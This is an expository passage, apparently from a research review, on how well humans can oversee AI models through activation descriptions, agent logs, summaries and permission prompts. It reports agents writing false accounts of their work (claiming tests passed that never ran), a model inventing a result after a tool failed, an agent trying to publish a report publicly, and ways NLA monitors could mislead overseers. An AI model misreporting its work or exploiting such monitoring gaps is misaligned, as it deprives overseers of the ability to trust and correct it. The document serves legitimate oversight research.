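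A description can reconstruct well by copying the source text, without explaining anything. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, it reached an FVE of 0.64. A version of the NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, but its longest verbatim quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copied words alone can therefore reach an FVE in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report.

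To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which another language model judged each description against the source text and likely continuations. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did little harm to most other scores, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one judged throughout training mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement". The judge also ignored claims about the network's internal state, which are the ones an overseer most needs to trust, because it couldn't check them.

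### Pooling for long transcripts

Bazzani and Mossing cover a long transcript with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations from a stretch of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. They trained one version on stretches of up to 256 tokens. With 256-token stretches, the migration log would need 27 descriptions. Their NLAs write at most 150 tokens per description, so the full set would be at most about 3,000 words, or 13 minutes of reading. With 16-token stretches, reading the descriptions could take over three hours.

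Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and dilutes whatever appears at only one of them. When Qwen invented a result after a tool failed to return one, signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. Averaging over more tokens therefore made the invention easier to detect, until the average included tokens outside the passage. The secret words appeared mostly at the first token of the model's reply, so including any more tokens made them harder to recover. Training on averages reduced this loss but didn't remove it. An auditor would have to choose how many tokens to average before knowing how many the problem spans.

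### Swapping the meanings of words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the backup failed" wherever it would have written "the backup succeeded", and the other way round. The reconstructor reverses the swap before it does anything else. If σ stands for the swap, AV for the verbaliser and AR for the reconstructor, then

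(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

so every rebuilt activation is the same as before, and so is every score that depends only on rebuilt activations. The mutual information between activation and text is also unchanged. But an overseer who reads the text as ordinary English now believes the opposite of the truth about the backup.

The warm start and the penalty on drifting make such a neat reversal unlikely, and Denamganaï notes that among the NLAs that training produces, those that reconstruct better could still be more readable. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that gives some evidence that an NLA can reconstruct well without being readable. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

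Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related argument that doesn't depend on swapping the vocabulary. They imagine a description that reads roughly "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to locate the activation. The second half is the explanation, and replacing it with a false one changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activation.

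Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence beyond reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the state and the output, but argue that it doesn't settle what the state is, such as a belief or a response to an instruction. Their objection is strongest where nobody can independently check what the model believed, as when descriptions suggested that, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, Claude recognised that it was being tested. The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic, but it would also do so if the state only registered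 that prompts looked artificial.

### Picking out the true account

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can recover from the descriptions, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Each test presented a short true account of a conversation alongside up to eight false ones. In the easier version, the false accounts described other conversations. In the harder version, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, for example by replacing a "reality-shifting" adventure with a "time-traveling" one.

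A reader's score was the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one. Because an edited account can look suspicious by itself, Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and reported the gain over that baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 in the harder version, against a baseline of 0.563. This gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the largest possible gain, 0.437.

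In the easier version, readers of Qwen's activations or descriptions gained 58% to 74%, except for one small text-comparison model that gained almost nothing. The next table gives the gains for Qwen in the harder version, where the true account was either left as first written or reworded so that it no longer shared phrasing with the false ones.

| Reader | Evidence | Original wording | Reworded |
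|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | Description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | Description | 17.8% | 2.0% (not significant) |
| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% (not significant) |

A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to extract information from activations. The language model gained about 25% from Gemma's descriptions with either wording. Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so private meanings shared by the verbaliser and reconstructor don't explain the poor results.

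These scores can be converted roughly into bits by assuming that every test had eight false accounts and that wrong choices were evenly spread. The language model reading Qwen's descriptions chose the right conversation about 75% of the time, which corresponds to 1.6 of the 3.2 bits needed. Among edited accounts, it chose correctly about 32% of the time, which corresponds to 0.2 bits, though the description from the wrong conversation would already have given 0.07 bits. The second estimate is especially rough because more than half of the harder tests had fewer than eight false accounts.

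The conversation alone determines which of these accounts is true, so by the data processing inequality, a description can't contain more information about that than the transcript does. The near-perfect results from the transcript are partly due to how the false accounts were selected, since Denamganaï kept only those that a judge reading the same transcript had rejected. An overseer with the transcript wouldn't need an NLA for this task. The results matter because an NLA that loses such details may also lose details that nobody can check.

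### A hint that never reached the text

Denamganaï's second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript alone. For example, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question with B but switched to D when the prompt said that a professor favoured D. In a matching case, the professor favoured B and Qwen kept its original answer. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so telling the two cases apart requires a run without the hint.

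The activation contained some of this information. For Qwen, a linear probe ranked a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't 73% of the time on one set of questions and 72% on another. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 76%. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% after Denamganaï removed a shortcut based on knowing the right answers. Here the verbaliser lost this information when it turned the activation into text.

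The result covers one task and one point in each transcript. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs did improve at a similar task early in training, but their judge also had 48 labelled descriptions, from which it could learn indirect signs that a hint had worked.

### The wrong measure of distortion

An NLA's distortion measure is the squared distance between activations, but an overseer cares about wrong verdicts. Suppose a description that doesn't mention the backup has an FVE of 0.750, and whether the backup succeeded accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activation. If the reconstructor treats the text as true, adding a correct statement about the backup raises the FVE to 0.751, and adding a false one lowers it to 0.747. The same false statement could lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict on whether to keep the migration. Getting the general topic right may raise the FVE hundreds of times as much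 as the correct statement about the backup does, but it doesn't help the reviewer, who already knows the topic.

An obvious remedy is to change the loss. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that let a reader reject false accounts, but hasn't yet tested this. Training this way would require accounts that developers know to be true or false, and these are hard to obtain for a model's intentions.

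Another remedy is to change what the NLA describes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and used an NLA to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models share, such as the topic of the conversation, so the secret makes up more of what remains. An auditor needs a suitable earlier version of the model to do this.

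### Models as readers

The readers in all these experiments were language models or simpler programs. Denamganaï used them because testing people at the same scale wasn't feasible. Two Anthropic researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and agreed with their automated grader 97% of the time. That checks the grader, but not whether descriptions help people make better decisions. Staff also read descriptions during real audits, but there was no comparison group.

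People could judge the descriptions less accurately than the model judges did, since the models can read thousands without tiring and were instructed to judge each account by what it asserts. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone made people more confident, and an NLA's descriptions are long, detailed and often wrong. But an experienced auditor may learn to disregard invented names and look for recurring themes, as Anthropic's researchers do. An experiment like Lim and colleagues', with NLA descriptions in place of reasoning steps, could measure how many of the remaining bits are reflected in a person's verdict.

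## Reviewing the record of what an AI agent did

When an AI agent orders food or looks up a price, a person can check the result, such as a shopping cart or a web page. A reviewer who has time to look can therefore verify the agent's record more easily than a description of an activation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check agents' work. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

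The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and can run code. Its record starts with a plan and lists every action in words under each step, with a summary for each group of actions. Screenshots taken at regular intervals appear beside this text, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The final answer comes at the end. Nine of the twelve people in the first study complained that the record was too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

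### Garlic puffs and aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results below reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetisers to a file | 10 | 5 |
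| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Reading speed can't explain this mistake, because the difference between two items and three is about one bit. The participant relied on the agent's account even though the browser was on the same screen.

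The aquarium task went wrong in less visible ways. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. Prices also varied by day, and three participants each wanted the agent to use a different one: the average, the highest or the weekend price. Whether its answer was right therefore depended on what the person wanted, and nobody had told the agent that.

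### Three ways to shorten the record

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished runs. The full record was available beside each summary.

The flowchart kept the main actions and their order, but dropped most of what happened within each action. The citation design was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with its claims linked to highlighted screenshots. It kept the evidence, but not always the order the agent found it in. The specification dropped most of the process. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, such as a train search set to Friday, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

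| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average minutes | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 | 2.75 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 | 2.08 |

People ranked the full record last for overall preference, at 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of them which format would best help them check an answer, the full record came first.

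The specification's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Each design was tested on a different set of three questions, two of them with wrong answers, so the 39% and 65% catch rates (9 and 15 out of 23) come from different problems. Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. People using the specification went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors partly because the summary confused them enough to make them read more.

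Six of the twelve people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if most runs with wrong answers look reasonable too. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to about 51%.

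### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

The third study tested an interface that linked the specification to the full record. Clicking on a requirement highlighted the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant that something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that its status was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

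| | Plain record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A value of −0.65 means the average catch with the new interface was about two thirds of a standard deviation quicker than with the plain record. If the times follow a bell curve, the average catch with the new interface was quicker than roughly three quarters of the catches with the plain record.

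With only twelve participants, the study can establish little. The interval for speed includes zero, so the interface may not have saved any time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in accuracy, but their data can't rule one out, because the interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation treats them as independent even though one person could miss several. The effect on confidence was also the largest of several subgroup effects, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

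People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of the plain record and the new interface. Accuracy differed only because people rejected two right answers when they had the plain record. A verdict carried about 0.19 bits with the plain record and 0.35 with the new interface, by the formula used earlier for exam answers, but those two verdicts account for the whole gap. Both figures are several times higher than the 0.035 bits for people reading full reasoning traces. One likely reason is that these participants could open a browser and do the task themselves.

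Low confidence also became less useful as a warning of errors. With the plain record, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 on average when the answer was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A company that rechecked the approvals its reviewers were least confident in would have caught some errors with the plain record, but with the new interface the confidence ratings would not have helped it choose which approvals to recheck.

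The green ticks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. They added the ticks by hand, following the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a tick. Readers could learn from a tick only what the agent had concluded, which they already knew from its answer.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found much the same pattern with a different tool, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and searches in place. Fourteen people checked an agent's answers and corrected them where necessary. Those who succeeded took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly (82% with the tool and 75% without), but average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the tool.

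### What a summary is built to preserve

According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a list of actions detailed enough to expose an error is too long to read, while a summary of the overall process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce too much material, too fast, for an overseer to follow.

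Part of this dilemma comes from the choice of distortion measure. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to price the aquarium passes and makes up the child's price in one of them. If distortion is the share of steps that a summary gets wrong or leaves out, a summary that describes the expected route has a distortion of only 5%, because it is right about the other 19 steps. But the same summary would also fit a run in which the agent had found the real price, so the reader can't tell from it whether the answer is right. The reviewer needs the sentence "the child's price is an estimate", which has a distortion of 95% because it leaves out the other 19 steps.

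A flowchart keeps distortion low by the first measure, while a specification aims to limit the number of wrong verdicts. If wrong verdicts are what matter, most of the record can be left out.

Zhang and colleagues report that two researchers labelled 96 agent runs step by step. A reader needed only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run to trace the answer. But the labels covered only the steps behind the agent's answer, so they can't include a page the agent should have opened but didn't.

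A specification has the same weakness, because somebody has to know which requirements matter, and an assumption nobody noticed won't be on the list. Several participants in the third study wondered whether the agent had missed better sources, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The order of steps can matter too. One participant in the second study treated everything after an early error as unreliable, and found this harder with the citation design, which could reverse the order.

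### Reports that agents write themselves

Researchers or a separate tool wrote the summaries in these experiments, but in everyday use the agent usually writes the report on its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

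Leaving out ten of every eleven actions needn't matter if the report keeps those relevant to the verdict, but some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the text of the test files without running them. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log showed no such command.

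Developers tend to rely on these claims. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and five treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said they looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. But in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents left an average of 28% of their planned steps undone.

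Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from how they measured resemblance. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan. The further the agent strays, the closer the report can be to the plan than to the log. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems to be that agents change their accounts of their work to fit their plans.

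### A run drawn as a workflow

A picture of the process worked much better in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's finished run into a diagram with a box for each operation and arrows for the data passing between them. The reviewer can open a box to see the operation's inputs and outputs, or run that operation again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents took part in 46 sessions, half of which included the diagram. In each session they read a workplace scenario and the request to the agent, watched a replay of the run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They always had the request, a checklist of progress and the final output. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78% without it. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions (65%) with the diagram and 7 of 23 (30%) without, a significant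 difference.

| What was wrong | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a third spreadsheet, for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

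The type of error probably explains much of the success. Swapping two destinations changes one bit, which appears in the diagram as two arrows leading to the wrong places. The missing spreadsheet appears as a missing branch, which participants could notice because the scenario had told them to expect three. The diagram helped least with the fictional place, which is a mistake inside a box. Most of the mistakes in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowchart study were also of this kind, such as a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. A diagram of the process keeps most of what a reviewer needs to spot an error in the process itself, but it can omit everything needed to spot a wrong result from a sensible step.

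*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Twelve developers spent 20 minutes at a time examining runs they knew had failed and looking for the causes. They identified an average of 3.67 failures with summaries arranged in layers, from the overall plan down to single operations, and 2.25 with the ordinary log. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped steps.

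Trace2Flow was also tested against a weaker baseline. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their interface with the full record, so it mostly rearranged information that people already had. Wu and colleagues gave people without the diagram only a checklist and the output, so the diagram added new information. For the customer reviews, people couldn't tell from the output alone that the agent had read the old reviews and then ignored them.

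A more serious limitation is that every run in the study contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the diagram could have raised scores just by making people more suspicious. Without error-free runs, the results can't show how much information a verdict carried. The gains differed across the four tasks, which suggests that suspicion wasn't the whole cause, but this is weak evidence because each cell had only five or six sessions.

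Accuracy also varied with how people checked the agent's work. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the diagram were wrong in both of theirs. Those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the diagram and 6 of 10 without it. People chose how to check, so some of this difference may come from more careful people comparing more sources. One participant who did not compare sources accepted the CV run because the folder held three CVs and the spreadsheet had three rows.

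## Approving an AI agent's commands one at a time

Someone who reviews a finished run makes one decision about all of it, but many agents also pause during the run before a risky action and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found these permission prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined, and noted that one request to a coding agent can trigger dozens of them.

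An approval prompt usually shows the command and very little about its effects. An agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. Even a careful developer can't tell from the command what that code does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the cases. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

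### One dangerous command among many

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

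A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to show them commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor and told only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those it would have allowed. Anthropic made the check the default on most of its plans in August 2026.

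Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support that change to its own product. With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two points either way. It is less certain that developers behave this way on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of the 107 developers who answered questions about permission prompts said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The rate on live systems could therefore be higher than 13.6%.

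Anthropic's production data offer some support for the result. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which of the two to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could hide large differences between people. Everyone might catch about one in seven, or one person in seven might read every prompt while the rest read none. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Careful readers also work more slowly, so fewer of them may have reached 50 prompts, and this could explain part of the drop. Anthropic's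 article doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. The earlier article acknowledges that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### How many bits a click carries

The information in a click depends on how differently people treat dangerous and ordinary commands. Suppose they reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones. If half of all commands were dangerous, they would reject 8.3% overall, and the formula used earlier for exam answers gives

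h(0.083) − ½ × h(0.136) − ½ × h(0.03) = 0.413 − 0.287 − 0.097 = 0.03 bits

out of a possible 1 bit, close to the 0.035 bits for people who judged exam answers with a full reasoning trace.

Dangerous commands are surely much rarer than that. If one in a thousand is dangerous, 100,000 prompts would turn out like this.

| | Dangerous commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 2,997 |
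| Approved | 86 | 96,903 |

Before the overseer approves or rejects a command, the uncertainty about whether it is dangerous is only 0.0114 bits. The decision removes about 0.00015 bits, or 1.3% of that uncertainty. Approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.09%, and only about one in 220 rejected commands is dangerous.

The 13.6% comes from the testers but the 3% comes from ordinary users, and the one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption. The result is also sensitive to the 3%. With half of commands dangerous, a click would carry 0.05 bits if the testers rejected 1% of ordinary commands, but only 0.002 bits if they rejected 10%.

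People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independently funded experiment with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. If half the actions had been overreaching, each click would have carried 0.26 bits, about nine times the estimate for Claude Code.

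Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants had nothing else to do and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an overreaching action. The prompts also described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. A user can tell what will happen from a sentence about buying a lounge pass, but not from "python3 setup.py".

### When approving everything makes sense

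If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything unread (the zero-bit policy) is wrong 0.1% of the time. The clicks in the table are wrong 3.1% of the time if every rejection of an ordinary command counts as a mistake, because people reject many more ordinary commands than dangerous ones. Some of those rejections may be sensible, since a user can dislike a harmless command. But if none are, and wrongly rejecting a command is as bad as wrongly approving one, users would do better to approve everything unread.

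The clicks in the table beat blind approval only once a missed danger is about 220 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If a wrongful rejection wastes one minute, a missed danger would have to waste a little under four hours, and deleting a production database could easily waste more. Above a ratio of about 1,120, refusing every command does better still, which in practice means keeping the agent away from that database.

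The overseer's time also matters. Suppose that reading a command carefully takes 20 seconds and always catches a dangerous one, while a glance takes 2 seconds and catches it 13.6% of the time. Finding one dangerous command then takes about 5.6 hours of careful reading or 4.1 hours of glancing. Glancing saves only about 1.5 hours per dangerous command caught, and about six others get through for each one it catches.

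Knowing that a miss has serious consequences may not be enough to keep people alert. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an experiment on finding targets among distractors, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but how often a target appeared affected detection more than the reward did.

### Tired, or used to finding nothing

People miss rare targets even when they are fresh, so tiredness may not fully explain the drop from 17% to 5% over a session. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target present in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

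In their meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute such misses mainly to a shift in the decision threshold rather than a weaker ability to tell targets from distractors. Fifty harmless prompts in a row could shift a developer's threshold in the same way.

How much information was lost depends on whether the testers were tired or had shifted their threshold. Suppose that half of all commands are dangerous, and that early in a session people reject 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones. Each click then carries 0.043 bits of information about whether a command is dangerous. If only the threshold shifts, and people now reject 5% of dangerous commands, they would reject about 0.5% of ordinary ones, and each click would still carry 0.016 bits. If they reject 5% of dangerous commands but still reject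 3% of ordinary ones, they can barely tell the two apart, and each click carries only 0.002 bits. Anthropic hasn't published the testers' rejection rate for ordinary commands, so its figures are consistent with either explanation.

The remedies also differ, since a break might help a tired user, but someone who has learned that prompts are harmless may need to see a harmful one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. A coding tool could insert safe test prompts for the same purpose, but these would interrupt users more often and would probably lead them to reject more ordinary commands.

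### Fewer prompts

Hospitals had this problem before software companies did. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed over a million reminders, such as notices of due vaccines, that a records system had shown to 112 clinicians. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of accepting any one of them by 30%. If a clinician accepts 30% of reminders that appear alone, this pattern would give an average of 0.42 acceptances per visit with two reminders, 0.44 with three and 0.41 with four, so adding the fourth reduces the total number accepted.

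This calculation assumes that a difference between clinicians reflects an effect on each of them, but clinicians who get more reminders may have more complicated patients. Ancker and colleagues also found that acceptance was lower when more of the reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Repetition and competition between reminders therefore seem to matter more than total workload. Turan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, where sending every action to a simulated reviewer who tires was less safe than sending fewer.

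Part of the problem is the fixed overhead of each decision. A developer has to stop, remember what the agent is doing and work out what the command is for. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds and the developer is willing to spend 100 seconds on prompts in a session. With fifty prompts, overhead takes up 75 seconds and leaves half a second to read each command, enough to absorb 5 bits at 10 bits per second. With only five prompts, the developer has 18.5 seconds to read each command, enough for 185 bits.

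But more time per prompt doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. People spent an average of 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 in the first version, where they reviewed every action. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly fewer than the 59.6% they blocked before.

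A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. When a prompt concerned an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Yan's data aren't enough to determine why. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

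### Larger decisions

A plan covers many commands at once and shows the user what they are for. The user's answer can also carry more information. By the entropy formula, a click can carry at most 0.19 bits when users reject 3% of commands, while a verdict on a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits when they reject 39% of plans.

Those bits may have little to do with danger. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a guide to Claude Code, the only way to refuse a plan is to choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change, so someone who prefers a different software library chooses the same option as someone who notices the plan would delete live data. Anthropic's study planted its dangerous commands in permission prompts, not plans, so the 39% can't be compared with the 13.6%. The comment that follows a refusal can still give the agent far more information than the click. At one bit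 per character, "leave the billing table alone" holds nearly 30 bits.

Users can also check an agent's work at intervals. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules these checks to minimise the total time spent checking and redoing work. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. In an earlier interview, one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but the researchers didn't include that approach in the comparison. They also measured time, not whether users missed dangerous actions.

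Experienced users already seem to be moving towards larger decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be focusing on moments when something looks wrong, but an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

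Approving a plan doesn't solve this, because a plan rarely covers what the agent will do if a step fails. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have needed another prompt at that point. Prompts would appear less often if they were reserved for actions that are hard to reverse, and in this case the prompt could show the command with a note that anyone will be able to read the report.

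## Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

A user who approves "python3 setup.py" without reading the script could have read it first, but most people won't do that much work for one prompt. An explanation can save them some of that work, even if it contains only information they could have found themselves. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to measure this help and identify where it is lost.

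### What an ideal reader could gain

Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Each decision earns a payoff, such as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal reader who has the information V, knows how often it goes with each possible truth, and always chooses the best action. R(∅) is the average payoff of the best blind policy. If X is all the evidence about a case and A is the decision a person makes without the explanation, then

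theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅)

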